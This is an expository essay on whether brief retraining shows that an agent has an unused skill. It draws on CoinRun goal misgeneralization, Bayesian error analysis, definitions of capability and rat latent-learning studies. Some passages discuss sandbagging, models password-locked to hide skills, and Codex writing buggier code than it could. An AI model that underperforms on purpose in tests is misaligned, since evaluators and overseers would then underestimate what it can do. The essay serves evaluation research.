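# Brief retraining as a test of whether an agent already has a skill it does not use

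## The retraining test and the inference behind it

Brief retraining means training an already trained agent a little more to see whether a missing behavior appears quickly. An "agent" is anything that learns and then acts on what it observes, from a program that plays a video game to a language model that answers questions. When an agent fails to do something, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not use it, and its behavior can look the same in both cases. Retraining is meant to distinguish the two, because an agent that already has the skill has less left to learn.

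A latent skill is one the agent has before the retraining but does not show in ordinary use. Elicitation means bringing out a latent skill, as opposed to teaching the agent a skill it never had.

### An agent that runs past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left of the level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and the coin is the only source of reward.

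Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as competently as before, but it generally ran straight to the end of the level wherever the coin was. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as though it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Here the substitute goal seems to be "move right". To rule out "move to the wall", they made the end wall permeable, and the agent passed through and kept going in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

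This agent's score doesn't show whether it could have steered to a coin somewhere else or never learned to. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the route anyway, and the small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive.

To steer to a coin, an agent must at least notice it in an unfamiliar place and be able to get there. The agent can clearly navigate, but whether it notices the coin is disputed. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) used tools that identify which features of the image a CoinRun network's internal activity responds to. One feature appeared to detect coins on ordinary levels, but when the coins were moved, they showed up in several features, mixed in with buzzsaws or colored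 ground. The post called these results "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton commented on the post that the network came from a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar to it than intended.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) argue more firmly for "never learned to" in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained a second program to decide when the CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. When this helper saw the raw picture, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with the coin absent. When it saw only the agent's internal summary of the picture, it called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. That may be right, but the summary could contain coin information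 that the helper didn't use. The helper may have relied on ledges because they were easier to learn from.

Langosco and colleagues found that agents went after the coin far more reliably when just 2% of their training levels had it in a random place. This kind of agent can therefore learn the skill from fairly few suitable levels. But those levels were part of the agents' original training, so the result shows very little about what a finished agent can already do. To test that, one could train a finished agent briefly on levels with moved coins and measure how soon it goes after them.

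### What a few training steps do

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action after observing the current state at each time step. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) follows this standard description. In CoinRun, the state is the picture on the screen and the action is a move. In a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. In both, the policy is a neural network, which amounts to a very long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

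Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time. The training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the network's output is bad, and works out for every parameter which direction would lower it. Then it nudges them all that way. One such nudge is a gradient step, and in its simplest form it reads

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss in each parameter, and η for the learning rate, the size of the nudge (0.0005 in the CoinRun experiments, which used a more elaborate version of the rule).

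The source of the loss depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the experimenter supplies demonstrations of the task done correctly, and the model learns to reproduce them. The loss on a demonstration is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts instead, a reward function scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. (More exactly, the aim is to maximize expected future reward, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less.) This difference matters for the test because a demonstration can show an agent something it has never done, while a reward can only strengthen what the agent already does at least occasionally.

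A handful of steps may change behavior so much partly because they leave the underlying skill unchanged. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports cases in which fine-tuning put a "wrapper" over an existing capability. When the experimenters removed the wrapper, or trained the model to forget it, the model did well on its original task again.

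The rest is arithmetic. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, look at reinforcement learning that penalizes a model for drifting away from its starting point, a common arrangement for language models. Take two possible responses, a and b. If p is the probability of a response before training, q its probability at the end of ideal training, R its reward and β the strength of the penalty, then

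log [q(a)/q(b)] = log [p(a)/p(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)]/β

Suppose the model gives response a once in a thousand tries and response b otherwise, and let β be 0.1. If the reward for a is half a point higher than for b, training raises a's share from 0.1% to about 13%. If the reward is a full point higher, the share rises to about 96%. The model could produce a before training, but so rarely that an observer would probably never have seen it. Li and Liu conclude that better performance after training is not enough to show a new capability.

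The formula describes where training ends up but not how many steps it takes to get there, a limit that bears directly on the retraining test.

### From fast learning to an existing skill

If an agent shows a behavior after very little retraining, it probably already had the skill, because an agent that lacks a skill takes a long time to learn it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a provisional definition of capability, adapted from the 2021 paper on the code-writing model Codex. Under this definition, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning gets it to do the task, and does so quickly compared with learning from scratch.

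The weak point is the opening premise, because it is a claim about other agents, the ones without the skill. Probability theory shows how much hangs on it. Write S for "the agent had the skill" and F for "the agent learned fast". Then Bayes' rule gives

P(S|F) = P(F|S) P(S) / [P(F|S) P(S) + P(F|not S) P(not S)]

Suppose P(S) is 0.5 and 95% of agents with the skill learn fast. If only 5% of agents without the skill learn fast, then an agent that learns fast has a 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025) = 95% probability of having the skill. If half of the agents without the skill learn fast, that probability drops to about 66%. The tested agent's behavior is the same in both cases, and the probability drops only because fast learning is more common among agents without the skill.

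The table extends the calculation. In every row 95% of agents with the skill learn fast.

| Agents without the skill that learn fast | Probability of the skill after fast learning, from even odds | The same, if the skill was a 1-in-10 guess beforehand | Probability of the skill after slow learning, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 68% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 35% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 17% | 9% |
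| 95% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The starting guess matters a good deal. If the skill was unlikely to begin with, fast learning still leaves about one chance in three that it was absent, even when the test separates skilled from unskilled agents well. Slow learning can remain good evidence that the skill was absent even when fast learning is only weak evidence that it was present. If half of the unskilled agents learn fast, a fast result raises the experimenter's estimate that the skill was present only from 50% to 66%, while a slow result lowers it from 50% to 9%.

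An agent can learn a skill quickly without having had it before. Some tasks are easy, and sometimes the retraining examples reveal the answer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use toy models in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* to show that one example can remove many bits of uncertainty about the underlying rule. An agent may also have all the parts of a skill but never have combined them, and this may well be true of the CoinRun agent. After 200 million time steps, it can time a jump and avoid an enemy. If brief retraining with moved coins made it go after them, it might have learned only then that the coin is worth steering toward. Whether that counts as an old skill or a new one depends on what one means by having a skill. An experimenter can, however, measure how fast a control learner, a comparable agent known to lack the skill, learns from the same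 retraining.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a verdict of "latent skill" on an agent that learned the skill during the retraining, or a verdict of "deliberately withheld" on an agent that withheld nothing. A miss is a verdict of "no skill" on an agent that already had it. In the calculation above, the 5% and the 50% are false-alarm rates among agents without the skill. The miss rate is also 5%, the share of agents with the skill that still learn slowly.

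Changing the retraining budget, the limit the experimenter sets on the extra training, reduces one error but increases the other. A larger budget makes the test less likely to miss a latent skill that takes longer to elicit, but more likely to credit an agent with a skill it only learned during retraining.

Not every miss comes from too small a budget, though. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to find cheese that always lay somewhere near the upper right corner of a maze. For the last third of its 75 million time steps they replaced the reward with one learned from a language model's judgments of which runs were better, and kept the training mazes as they were. For most sizes of the region in which the cheese could lie, the agent afterwards got more cheese in mazes where it lay anywhere at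 all. There was no such gain when the region had size 1, so that going to the cheese and going to the corner were the same thing throughout training. It would be a mistake to read this as a sign that the agent could not go after cheese. Nothing in those mazes gave it occasion to treat cheese and corner differently. (Twenty-five million steps is hardly brief, either, so the gains elsewhere are not strong evidence of a skill that was already there.)

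Reinforcement learning has a further way to miss, and a simple formula shows how large it is. Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the Codex paper, gives an example problem that the model solved with probability 0.005 per sample. If an experimenter allows 100 attempts and rewards only correct programs, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. In the other 61% of cases there is no success to reward, so the experimenter would see no improvement and might well conclude that the skill is absent. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is above 99%.

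The formula needs the true p. Chen and colleagues warn that using an estimate instead biases the result, and the bias isn't always small. If the 0.005 came from one correct program in 200 samples, their corrected estimator gives 50% for 100 attempts, while the plain formula gives 39%.

At least one success in many attempts also doesn't prove skill if luck could have produced it. The baseline agent in the replication picks up the coin in 55.5% of CoinRun levels, so it has a 98% chance of getting at least one coin in five levels.

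### From an existing skill to a motive

Even if the agent already had the skill, concluding that it could have used the skill and didn't want to requires separate evidence. That conclusion attributes a motivational deficit to the agent, meaning a failure to act that comes from what the agent pursues rather than what it can do. A game-playing program can have such a deficit without having anything like desire. Shah and colleagues, for example, attribute a goal to a model when its behavior amounts to performing some task well, and they do not require any internal representation of the goal.

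An existing skill can go unused for other reasons. The agent may not recognize that the situation calls for it, as with a network whose coin detector works only when the coin is in its usual place. Or the skill may be so unreliable that it rarely shows. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a study of language-model agents, notes that inconsistent behavior alone does not reveal whether an agent fails to represent its surroundings, misjudges the consequences of its actions, or forms a good judgment and then fails to act on it. The experimenters fitted simple formulas to read the model's ranking of possible actions from its internal activity, then compared that ranking with what the model did. They found that the model's internal activity contained a ranking, but the ranking did not determine which action the model chose.

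It isn't always clear what goal an agent pursues. The CoinRun network has one output that chooses moves and another that estimates how good the current position is. Langosco and colleagues found that the estimate was highest when the character was touching the end wall, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. Yet when the wall was permeable, the output that chooses moves took the character through it and further right. The two outputs therefore suggest different goals, neither of which is the coin.

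Brief retraining cannot by itself distinguish between these explanations. A few thousand steps of reward for moved coins might give the agent a reason to go after them, teach it to recognize a coin in an odd place, or make a shaky skill dependable, and the learning curve could look the same in each case. The uncertainties also multiply. If fast learning makes it 95% probable that the agent already had the skill, and motivation explains, say, 60% of cases in which a skill goes unused, the probability that motivation is the explanation is only 57%. With the 66% from the less favorable case in place of 95%, it falls to about 40%, so an experimenter who thinks the skill was probably there should still think that motivation is probably not the explanation.

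### Different remedies and different risks

An agent that lacks a skill needs to be taught it, but if an agent has the skill and puts its effort elsewhere, more practice does nothing and the designer has to change what training favors. Shah and colleagues give a clear example from a grid game in which an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. An agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, even though it already knew how to collect apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which contain stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

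The risks differ as well. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which did little harm. When they swapped the guide for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully and accumulated negative reward. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence leads to accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

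The first of the two inferences is often the more urgent one for people who have to decide whether a model is safe to release. Donoway and colleagues note that a latent skill and an absent one can start from the same score, but that a latent one may need only minimal data and computation to bring out, which puts it within reach of people with few resources. If the test missed a latent skill, the developer would plan for outsiders having to build it from nothing, when a few examples would be enough to bring it out. A false alarm can lead to a model being accused of sandbagging, that is, of performing below its ability in a test so that the testers underestimate it, when it was performing as well as it could. It can also lead the developer to try to correct the model's motives when the model needed to be taught the skill.

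## What it means to have a skill already

Whether a quick learner already had a skill depends partly on what counts as having one. The usual definitions agree on ordinary cases but differ on a fast learner that has never seen the task. Suppose a linguist invents a language of 40 words and trains a language model on a list that pairs each word with its English meaning. After a few passes through the list, the model can translate short sentences it was not trained on. It could not have known the words before the training, because they didn't exist. A definition that counts the model as having the skill before the retraining is too broad, and a test based on it will produce false positives.

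### The Codex definition

Chen and colleagues define capability in an appendix to the Codex paper on alignment, which they describe informally as whether a model intends to do what its user wants. They count a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, even if that capacity is latent, and they give two sufficient conditions. The first is that someone can get the model to do the task by changing the prompt, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by altering its internals directly, or by another technique that harnesses latent capabilities "rather than adding new capabilities". The second is that the model can do a different task that requires doing this one.

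An experimenter cannot apply the definition's phrase "rather than adding new capabilities" without already knowing whether the fine-tuning brought out a skill or added one. The retraining test is supposed to find that out, so using the definition to support the test is circular.

One could read the clause as applying only to the unnamed "other" techniques, so that a small amount of fine-tuning data is enough by itself. That avoids the circularity, but it implies that the model could already translate the invented language before anyone had invented it. The limit of one percent of the original training data is also very loose. For a model trained on 300 billion fragments of text, it allows three billion, the length of more than 20,000 long novels. A model could learn a great deal from that much text that it didn't know before.

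Shah and colleagues adapted this definition to require that retraining be quick compared with learning from scratch. Their version is measurable, but it still gives the wrong answer here. An untrained network would have to learn English before it could learn the 40 words, so the trained model passes easily. Its earlier training helps it learn the new language, even though that training included none of the language.

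The condition about a second task needs no retraining, but the experimenter has to be sure that the model couldn't do that task some other way. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a case where that assumption would have been wrong. The language model BERT did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from others. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three simple shortcuts largely explained the scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When they wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, the model's performance fell.

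Chen and colleagues define a model as misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred output and can distinguish situations where the user wants one from those where the user wants the other. They argued that the Codex models met this definition. When they put example code in the prompt, the models wrote buggier code after subtly buggy examples than after good ones, so they could evidently write better code than they did after the buggy examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

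They did not test whether the model could distinguish the two situations. They assumed that it "could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction" and inferred the capability from that. The assumption is very plausible, which is why it proves so little. Almost any language model could learn from a few examples to detect a fixed sentence in its prompt, even if it had ignored that sentence until then. (Chen and colleagues admit in a footnote that their definition has problems "which this margin is too small to contain".)

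### The dictionary in the training set

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines having a capability in terms of prompts, without fine-tuning. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the skill itself. In the paper's example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but putting a French-English dictionary in the prompt is not.

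This definition gives the right answer about the invented language, because before the retraining only a prompt that included the word list would get the model to produce the translations. But Greenblatt and colleagues point out two problems with it. It is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because a prompt that nobody has tried might bring it out. The definition also excludes skills that no prompt would elicit but a little fine-tuning easily would, even though people who can retrain the model could exploit them.

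Retraining examples can also supply the knowledge being tested, most obviously when they include the answers to the test. An agent retrained on 500 French words and tested on the same 500 can pass by memorizing them. Held-out tasks avoid this problem because they require the skill, but the agent cannot learn their answers from the retraining examples. In this case, the test would use French words outside the original 500, although a good guesser will still get some of those that look like English words.

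Success on held-out tasks is weaker evidence that an agent already had a skill when the skill is a short rule. Chen and colleagues built some of their test problems from simple instructions, such as adding the word "apples" after every word in a string. One worked example more or less reveals the rule, and an agent that has learned it will get every new string right. A single demonstration of French, however, teaches little beyond the words in it, so if the agent translated well afterwards, most of the skill must have come from somewhere else. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how much they teach, and Donoway and colleagues try to measure that amount in bits.

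Rewards can also reveal answers. On a question with four options, an agent that knows nothing and tries the options in turn needs 2.5 attempts on average to find the right one. If the experimenter repeats the same 100 questions and rewards correct answers, the agent can gradually learn all the answers from the rewards.

Several groups have found that a little fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, but Greenblatt and colleagues note that it isn't necessarily clear whether the fine-tuning elicits hidden capabilities or reintroduces them. To avoid this problem, they trained models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, so they knew what each model could do.

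### Knowing grammar and being able to learn it

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be "a knower". Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because humans are the kind of creature that can have knowledge. Someone who has learned grammar is a knower in a stronger sense, because they can use that knowledge at will if nothing external prevents it. Someone who is using it now, to recognize a particular letter A, is a knower in the fullest sense. Learning grammar takes repeated changes under instruction. A person who then uses it only goes from having knowledge to exercising it, and Aristotle thinks that whatever brings this about should not be called teaching. He adds that it would be absurd to say that a builder is altered by using his skill to build a house.

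This is very close to the difference between teaching and elicitation. The model that learns the invented language is being taught, however quickly it learns, because it starts out able to learn the language but hasn't yet learned it. But Aristotle's criteria are hard to apply to a neural network. Brief retraining changes the parameters whether it elicits a skill or teaches one, so a lack of change can't be the sign of elicitation. It also isn't obvious what a network does "at will".

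According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), the most prominent modern account of ability is the conditional analysis, under which someone has the ability to do something if they would do it if they tried. Many philosophers also separate general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player with no racquet, miles from a court, still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability to do so at that moment.

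Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to machine learning. On their account, a model has an ability if there are conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. They use "trying" for convenience, to mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output was directed at the task. It requires no desire or intention. They ask for reliability because a program that picks words at random will occasionally produce any given correct answer.

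To check whether a model is trying to do a task, the experimenter changes the input and observes the output. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is trying to add, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the sign. If the prompt had begun with an instruction to answer 57 to every question, changing the numbers would make no difference, and the correct answer would be a coincidence. The experimenter discards outputs that fail this check and judges the model's ability on the rest.

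By this standard the model could not translate the invented language before its retraining, since it would have tried and failed. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters, so they regard the retrained model as a different one, and their definition of having an ability does not involve retraining. But they say that success after very little fine-tuning is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. That seems right as a rule of thumb, but the invented language is an exception, because the model learned to translate it with very little computation.

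Harding and Sharadin's account is harder to apply to an agent that hardly ever tries. The CoinRun agent moves right wherever the coin is, so it isn't trying to reach the coin. Once the experimenter discards the runs in which the agent isn't trying, there may be none left to judge. Harding and Sharadin advise caution in claiming that a model has an ability when it tries on only a narrow range of inputs.

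They discuss an extreme version of this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's preferences between its outputs. They argue that this training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful and leaves its ability intact. It makes far fewer parameter updates than the original training, it penalizes large departures from the original model, and further fine-tuning or a clever prompt can easily get around it. But suppose it worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. One repair is to count a model as able only if something it has a real chance of doing would lead to success. That makes ability a matter of degree, since a language model gives at least a tiny probability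 to almost any text.

Another difficulty is that testing a thing for a disposition can give it that disposition. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) discusses an example that goes back to C. B. Martin, in which a device attached to a wire makes the wire able to conduct electricity as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire would conduct if touched, but it has no disposition to conduct until then. Likewise, the fast learner would translate the invented language after brief retraining, but it doesn't have that skill beforehand. Any definition of the form "would do it after brief retraining" therefore counts fast learners as already skilled. "Would do it if it tried" is safer because trying doesn't change the model's parameters, though a model may still learn a new rule from examples in a long prompt.

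### What happens when only the reward changes

*Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) examines theories on which an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to, or when "otherwise properly motivated". On such theories, an agent that lacks the motive can still have the ability, so an obvious experiment is to supply the motive and change nothing else. With a trained agent, that means changing the reward while keeping the inputs, the wording of the request and the answer format the same, and giving no demonstrations. But a reward also carries information about what the experimenter wants, which can help an agent that was already motivated.

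A language model might be able to multiply three-digit numbers exactly but nearly always give a rough figure. An experimenter then starts rewarding only exact answers. If the model gave rough answers because it was pursuing a goal such as brevity or a low score, exact answers should become common soon after it has produced a few for the reward to reinforce. They should be accurate from the start, and if the goal was a general one, such as keeping scores low, other skills might improve without being rewarded themselves. But if the model never gave an exact answer, there would be nothing to reinforce, and it would look just like a model without the skill unless the prompt described the new reward.

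An agent may leave a skill unused out of habit, because earlier training strengthened another response so much that the agent gives it whether or not it still serves any purpose. In that case the rough answers should continue for a while after they stop being rewarded, and the exact ones should then appear fully formed. In Li and Liu's formula, a stronger habit takes more reward to overcome. With β at 0.1, a response that the model gives once in a thousand tries needs a reward advantage of about 0.69 to become as likely as its rival, and a response that it gives once in a million tries needs about 1.38. The formula does not separate habit from preference, since both appear in it only as a low starting probability. An experimenter could try to tell them apart by checking whether the agent finds a new route to the same end when the old response no longer leads there, but even that can be inconclusive.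 The CoinRun agent that passed through the end wall and kept going may have had the goal of moving right, or only the habit.

The model might be able to give exact answers but fail to notice when they are called for. Suppose a small mark in the prompt is the signal, and the model overlooks it. If the experimenter rewards exact answers on marked problems and rough ones on the others, the model should improve gradually, making errors of both kinds while it learns what the mark means. If exact answers are rewarded on every problem, the mark no longer matters, and the model could recover as quickly as it would after a change of motive. The test is less reliable if the agent cannot perceive the cue at all. Trinh and colleagues think the CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If they are right, retraining the agent to reach moved coins would first have to teach it to perceive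 them. The agent would learn slowly, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it couldn't navigate.

A model can have a skill but score badly because the answer format is unfamiliar. Harding and Sharadin cite a case in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at a coding task between versions because of a superficial change in how it formatted its code, which the scoring method could not handle. If a model multiplies correctly 80% of the time but uses the required format only 2% of the time, it scores 1.6%. Retraining that rewards correct answers in the right format could raise this to 80%, a fiftyfold gain with no change in arithmetic or motive. The score should stop rising once it reflects all the problems the model could already solve. But a steep rise does not prove skill, because a model that guesses on four-option questions and has the same formatting problem would go from 0.5% to 25%.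 Rescoring the old answers by hand is much better and needs no retraining.

The model may have misread the request and be doing a different task well. Chen and colleagues print a problem that asks for a program that returns one value if a number is prime and another if it isn't. One of Codex's attempts checks whether the number is odd. From 3 to 8 the odd numbers are exactly the primes, so a reward for correct results on those numbers would never favor a real test for primes. If the inputs included 9 and 15, the shortcut would lose reward, and learning would depend on how often the model happened to try a real test. If misreading was the cause, the improvement should carry over to other requests that use the word "prime", and a clearer wording should work at once without changing the reward. Another of Codex's attempts does look for divisors and fails only for numbers below 2, which is some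 sign that the model could do better.

That second program works in ordinary cases but fails in unusual ones. A person's ability can be limited in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an ability "local" when someone can exercise it only in a narrow range of circumstances, like a tennis player who can serve only when there is hardly any wind. Chen and colleagues considered whether a similar limit explained their own result. If the buggy examples were unlike the model's training data, the model might have been unable to write good code after seeing them. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor because GitHub, the source of the training data, contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as single-character typing errors.

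Retraining the model with a reward for correct code could help settle whether it was confused or was matching the quality of the code in front of it. If it was confused, rewarding correct code after good examples should do little for its code after buggy ones, and rewarding correct code after buggy examples should help mainly with the kinds of bug it saw in retraining. If it was matching quality, rewarding correct code after a few kinds of bug should also improve its code after other kinds. Chen and colleagues did not report such an experiment.

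## Changing the reward for rats, children and pupils

Psychologists have been changing rewards to find out what a learner already knows since at least 1929, when H. C. Blodgett reported an experiment in which hungry rats explored a maze with an empty food box at the end. After several days he put food in the box and watched how quickly their errors fell. What the rats had learned before the food appeared is called latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show in behavior until there is a reason to use it.

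Croake (1973) reviewed this experiment and several dozen later ones in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento*. By his account, Blodgett's unfed rats entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once they had found food, they almost immediately made as few errors as rats that had found food all along.

### One meal against eleven

Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the better-known version in 1930. *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps* (Jensen, 2006) describes their maze as a chain of 14 T-shaped units. Each rat made one run a day. One group found food in the last box every day, and another never did. A third group found no food there for the first ten days, then found it every day from the eleventh.

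The third group first found food at the end of its run on day 11, so the food could not affect its performance until day 12. According to a textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the group did as well that day as the rats that had found food every day, although it had eaten in the maze only once and they had eaten there eleven times.

The other two groups help to rule out two simple explanations for the third group's sharp improvement. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a figure from another textbook, shows that the rats with daily food made steadily fewer errors over time. If one meal were enough to teach any rat the maze, these rats should have mastered it by their second run. The rats that never found food improved only a little over 17 days. They should have improved as sharply as the third group if that group had been about to improve anyway.

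Jensen points out, however, that two of the three groups came from a separate study, so the groups may have differed in more than their food. This doesn't affect the overnight drop in errors within the third group, but it weakens the judgment that the drop was too fast to be new learning, which depends on comparison with the other two.

Ten days in a maze might also make a rat a better learner without teaching it the route, because the rat gets used to the place. Jensen cites a 1971 article by Haraway, Bailey and Maples that offers "stimulus adaptation" as an alternative to latent learning. An experimenter can test this kind of explanation with a control group that gets used to everything except the maze. In 1931, G. W. Haney did something similar, giving one group of rats 72 hours in the maze over four nights while a control group spent its nights in a rectangular passage with no blind alleys.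 Both groups then ran the maze once a day for 18 days with food at the end. The rats that had explored the maze started with half as many errors as the controls and continued to make fewer. Karn and Porter compared exploring with mere handling in 1946, and exploring seemed to help more, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Hidden rewards in an empty maze

Many psychologists of the time, including Clark Hull, held that learning requires a reward. They could reply that even an empty maze contains rewards. MacCorquodale and Meehl built a copy of Blodgett's maze and let hungry rats explore it without food or water. After two days the rats tended to avoid the blind alleys, and MacCorquodale and Meehl concluded that getting out of a dead end had been a sufficient reward. Croake raises a similar objection to an experiment by Spence, Bergmann and Lippitt. They lifted their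 rats out of the end box after every run, so the rats could have come to associate that box with escape from the maze.

C. E. Buxton had already avoided the second problem in 1940. He put rats into a 12-unit maze and took them out at various points, so that no single place was associated with release. After three nights he put each rat, now hungry, in the food box, let it eat a few bites, and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored the maze found their way back to the food.

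J. P. Seward's 1949 experiment is simpler and more useful for the retraining test. His rats explored a maze with two end boxes for half an hour on each of three days. On the fourth day, after a last short exploration, he carried each rat to one of the boxes, where it found food, and then put the rat at the start of the maze. Most of the rats turned toward the box where they had found food. Control rats that had not explored the maze but were otherwise treated the same way did no better than chance. The food couldn't have strengthened a correct turn, because Seward had carried the rats to it. It gave them a reason to go to that box, but they must already have known the way.

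Punishment can also reveal what rats have already learned. Tolman and Gleitman let rats find food equally often in two end boxes, then took both boxes to another room, fed each rat in one and gave it an electric shock in the other. Two hours later, with the boxes back in place, 22 of 25 rats turned away from the side with the shock box. If the rats had chosen at random, at least 22 would have avoided that side in fewer than one in ten thousand experiments.

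Croake concludes, mainly from the experiments with free exploration, that learning without reward is real. Jensen, who looked at 48 introductory textbooks, is more cautious. He considers it an error to claim that the maze experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reward, or that behavioral theories could not explain them. In Hull's revised theory, for example, habits build up during the unfed runs and the food then supplies the incentive to act on them, although Hull still thought the habits needed some small reward to form. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that Tolman himself was continuing a debate within behaviorism, not rejecting behaviorism.

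Very little of this dispute matters for the retraining test. Hull and Tolman disagreed about how the rats learned the maze, but on both accounts the rats knew it by day 11. Even if escaping from dead ends did reward the unfed rats, they would still have learned the maze before the food arrived and made little use of what they knew.

### Rats that did not switch

Croake sorts the experiments into four types, following a 1951 review by Donald Thistlethwaite. The table shows how many reports he lists as positive and how many as negative.

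| What the rats did first | What the experimenter then changed | Latent learning found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a maze with little or no reward | Added food | 6 | 2 |
| Explored a maze freely (usually empty) | Added food or, in some cases, a shock | 9 | 2 |
| Ran a maze with food or water in it, while wanting neither | Made the rats hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Ran a maze with food or water in it, while hungry or thirsty | Gave the rats a different need | 6 | 11 |

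These counts probably overstate the effect. Croake lists Karn and Porter as positive although their result was not significant, and he looks harder for faults in the failures than in the successes. For example, neither Reynolds nor Meehl and MacCorquodale could reproduce Blodgett's result, and Croake suggests that this was because they used dry food where Blodgett had used wet mash. He may be right, but the explanation came after the fact. One of the two experiments he relies on most is also his own, from 1971.

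Many rats that learn to run to water when thirsty keep doing so when they are hungry instead. In the experiment in the last row, E. L. Walker trained thirsty rats for ten days, until 95% of them were choosing the water side. Spence and Lippitt had made their rats hungry instead of thirsty at about this point and found no switch to the food. Walker first took the water away and ran the rats for another seven days, still thirsty, until they were choosing the two sides equally often. When he then made them hungry, they chose the food side significantly more often than the other.

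So a strong habit can hide knowledge even after the motive has changed, and an experimenter who tests too early will miss that knowledge. But Walker's remedy has a drawback, because the rats visited the food side much more during those seven days than before, and some may have learned only then where the food was. Giving an agent more retraining has the same drawback, since it may learn the skill during the retraining.

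A change in the surroundings can also hide knowledge. In a second experiment, Seward swapped the two end boxes during exploration for some rats. For others, he moved the feeding box behind the start and hung cloth over the alleys to block their view of the room. Neither group did better than chance on the critical run. He concluded that the rats needed cues from both inside and outside the maze. If he had run only this experiment, he might have decided that rats learn nothing from exploring an empty maze.

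Not every animal tested this way shows earlier learning. James and Woodruff gave 65 earthworms unrewarded experience of a runway and a T-maze, then introduced a reward, and found no sign that the worms had learned anything beforehand.

### Children who watched an aggressive adult

In a 1965 experiment, Albert Bandura gave children different motives for imitating an adult. The children watched a film in which the adult behaved aggressively, with one of three endings: the adult was rewarded, the adult was punished, or nothing happened to the adult. According to Macmillan's textbook account, *Imitating the Actions of Others*, each child then played alone in a room with several toys, including an inflatable "Bobo doll". Children who had seen the punishment were much less likely to imitate the adult than children who had seen either of the other endings.

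The experimenter then asked each child to show what the adult had done, and gave snacks and stickers for every act the child reproduced. Nearly all the children now imitated the adult, and the ending they had seen made no difference.

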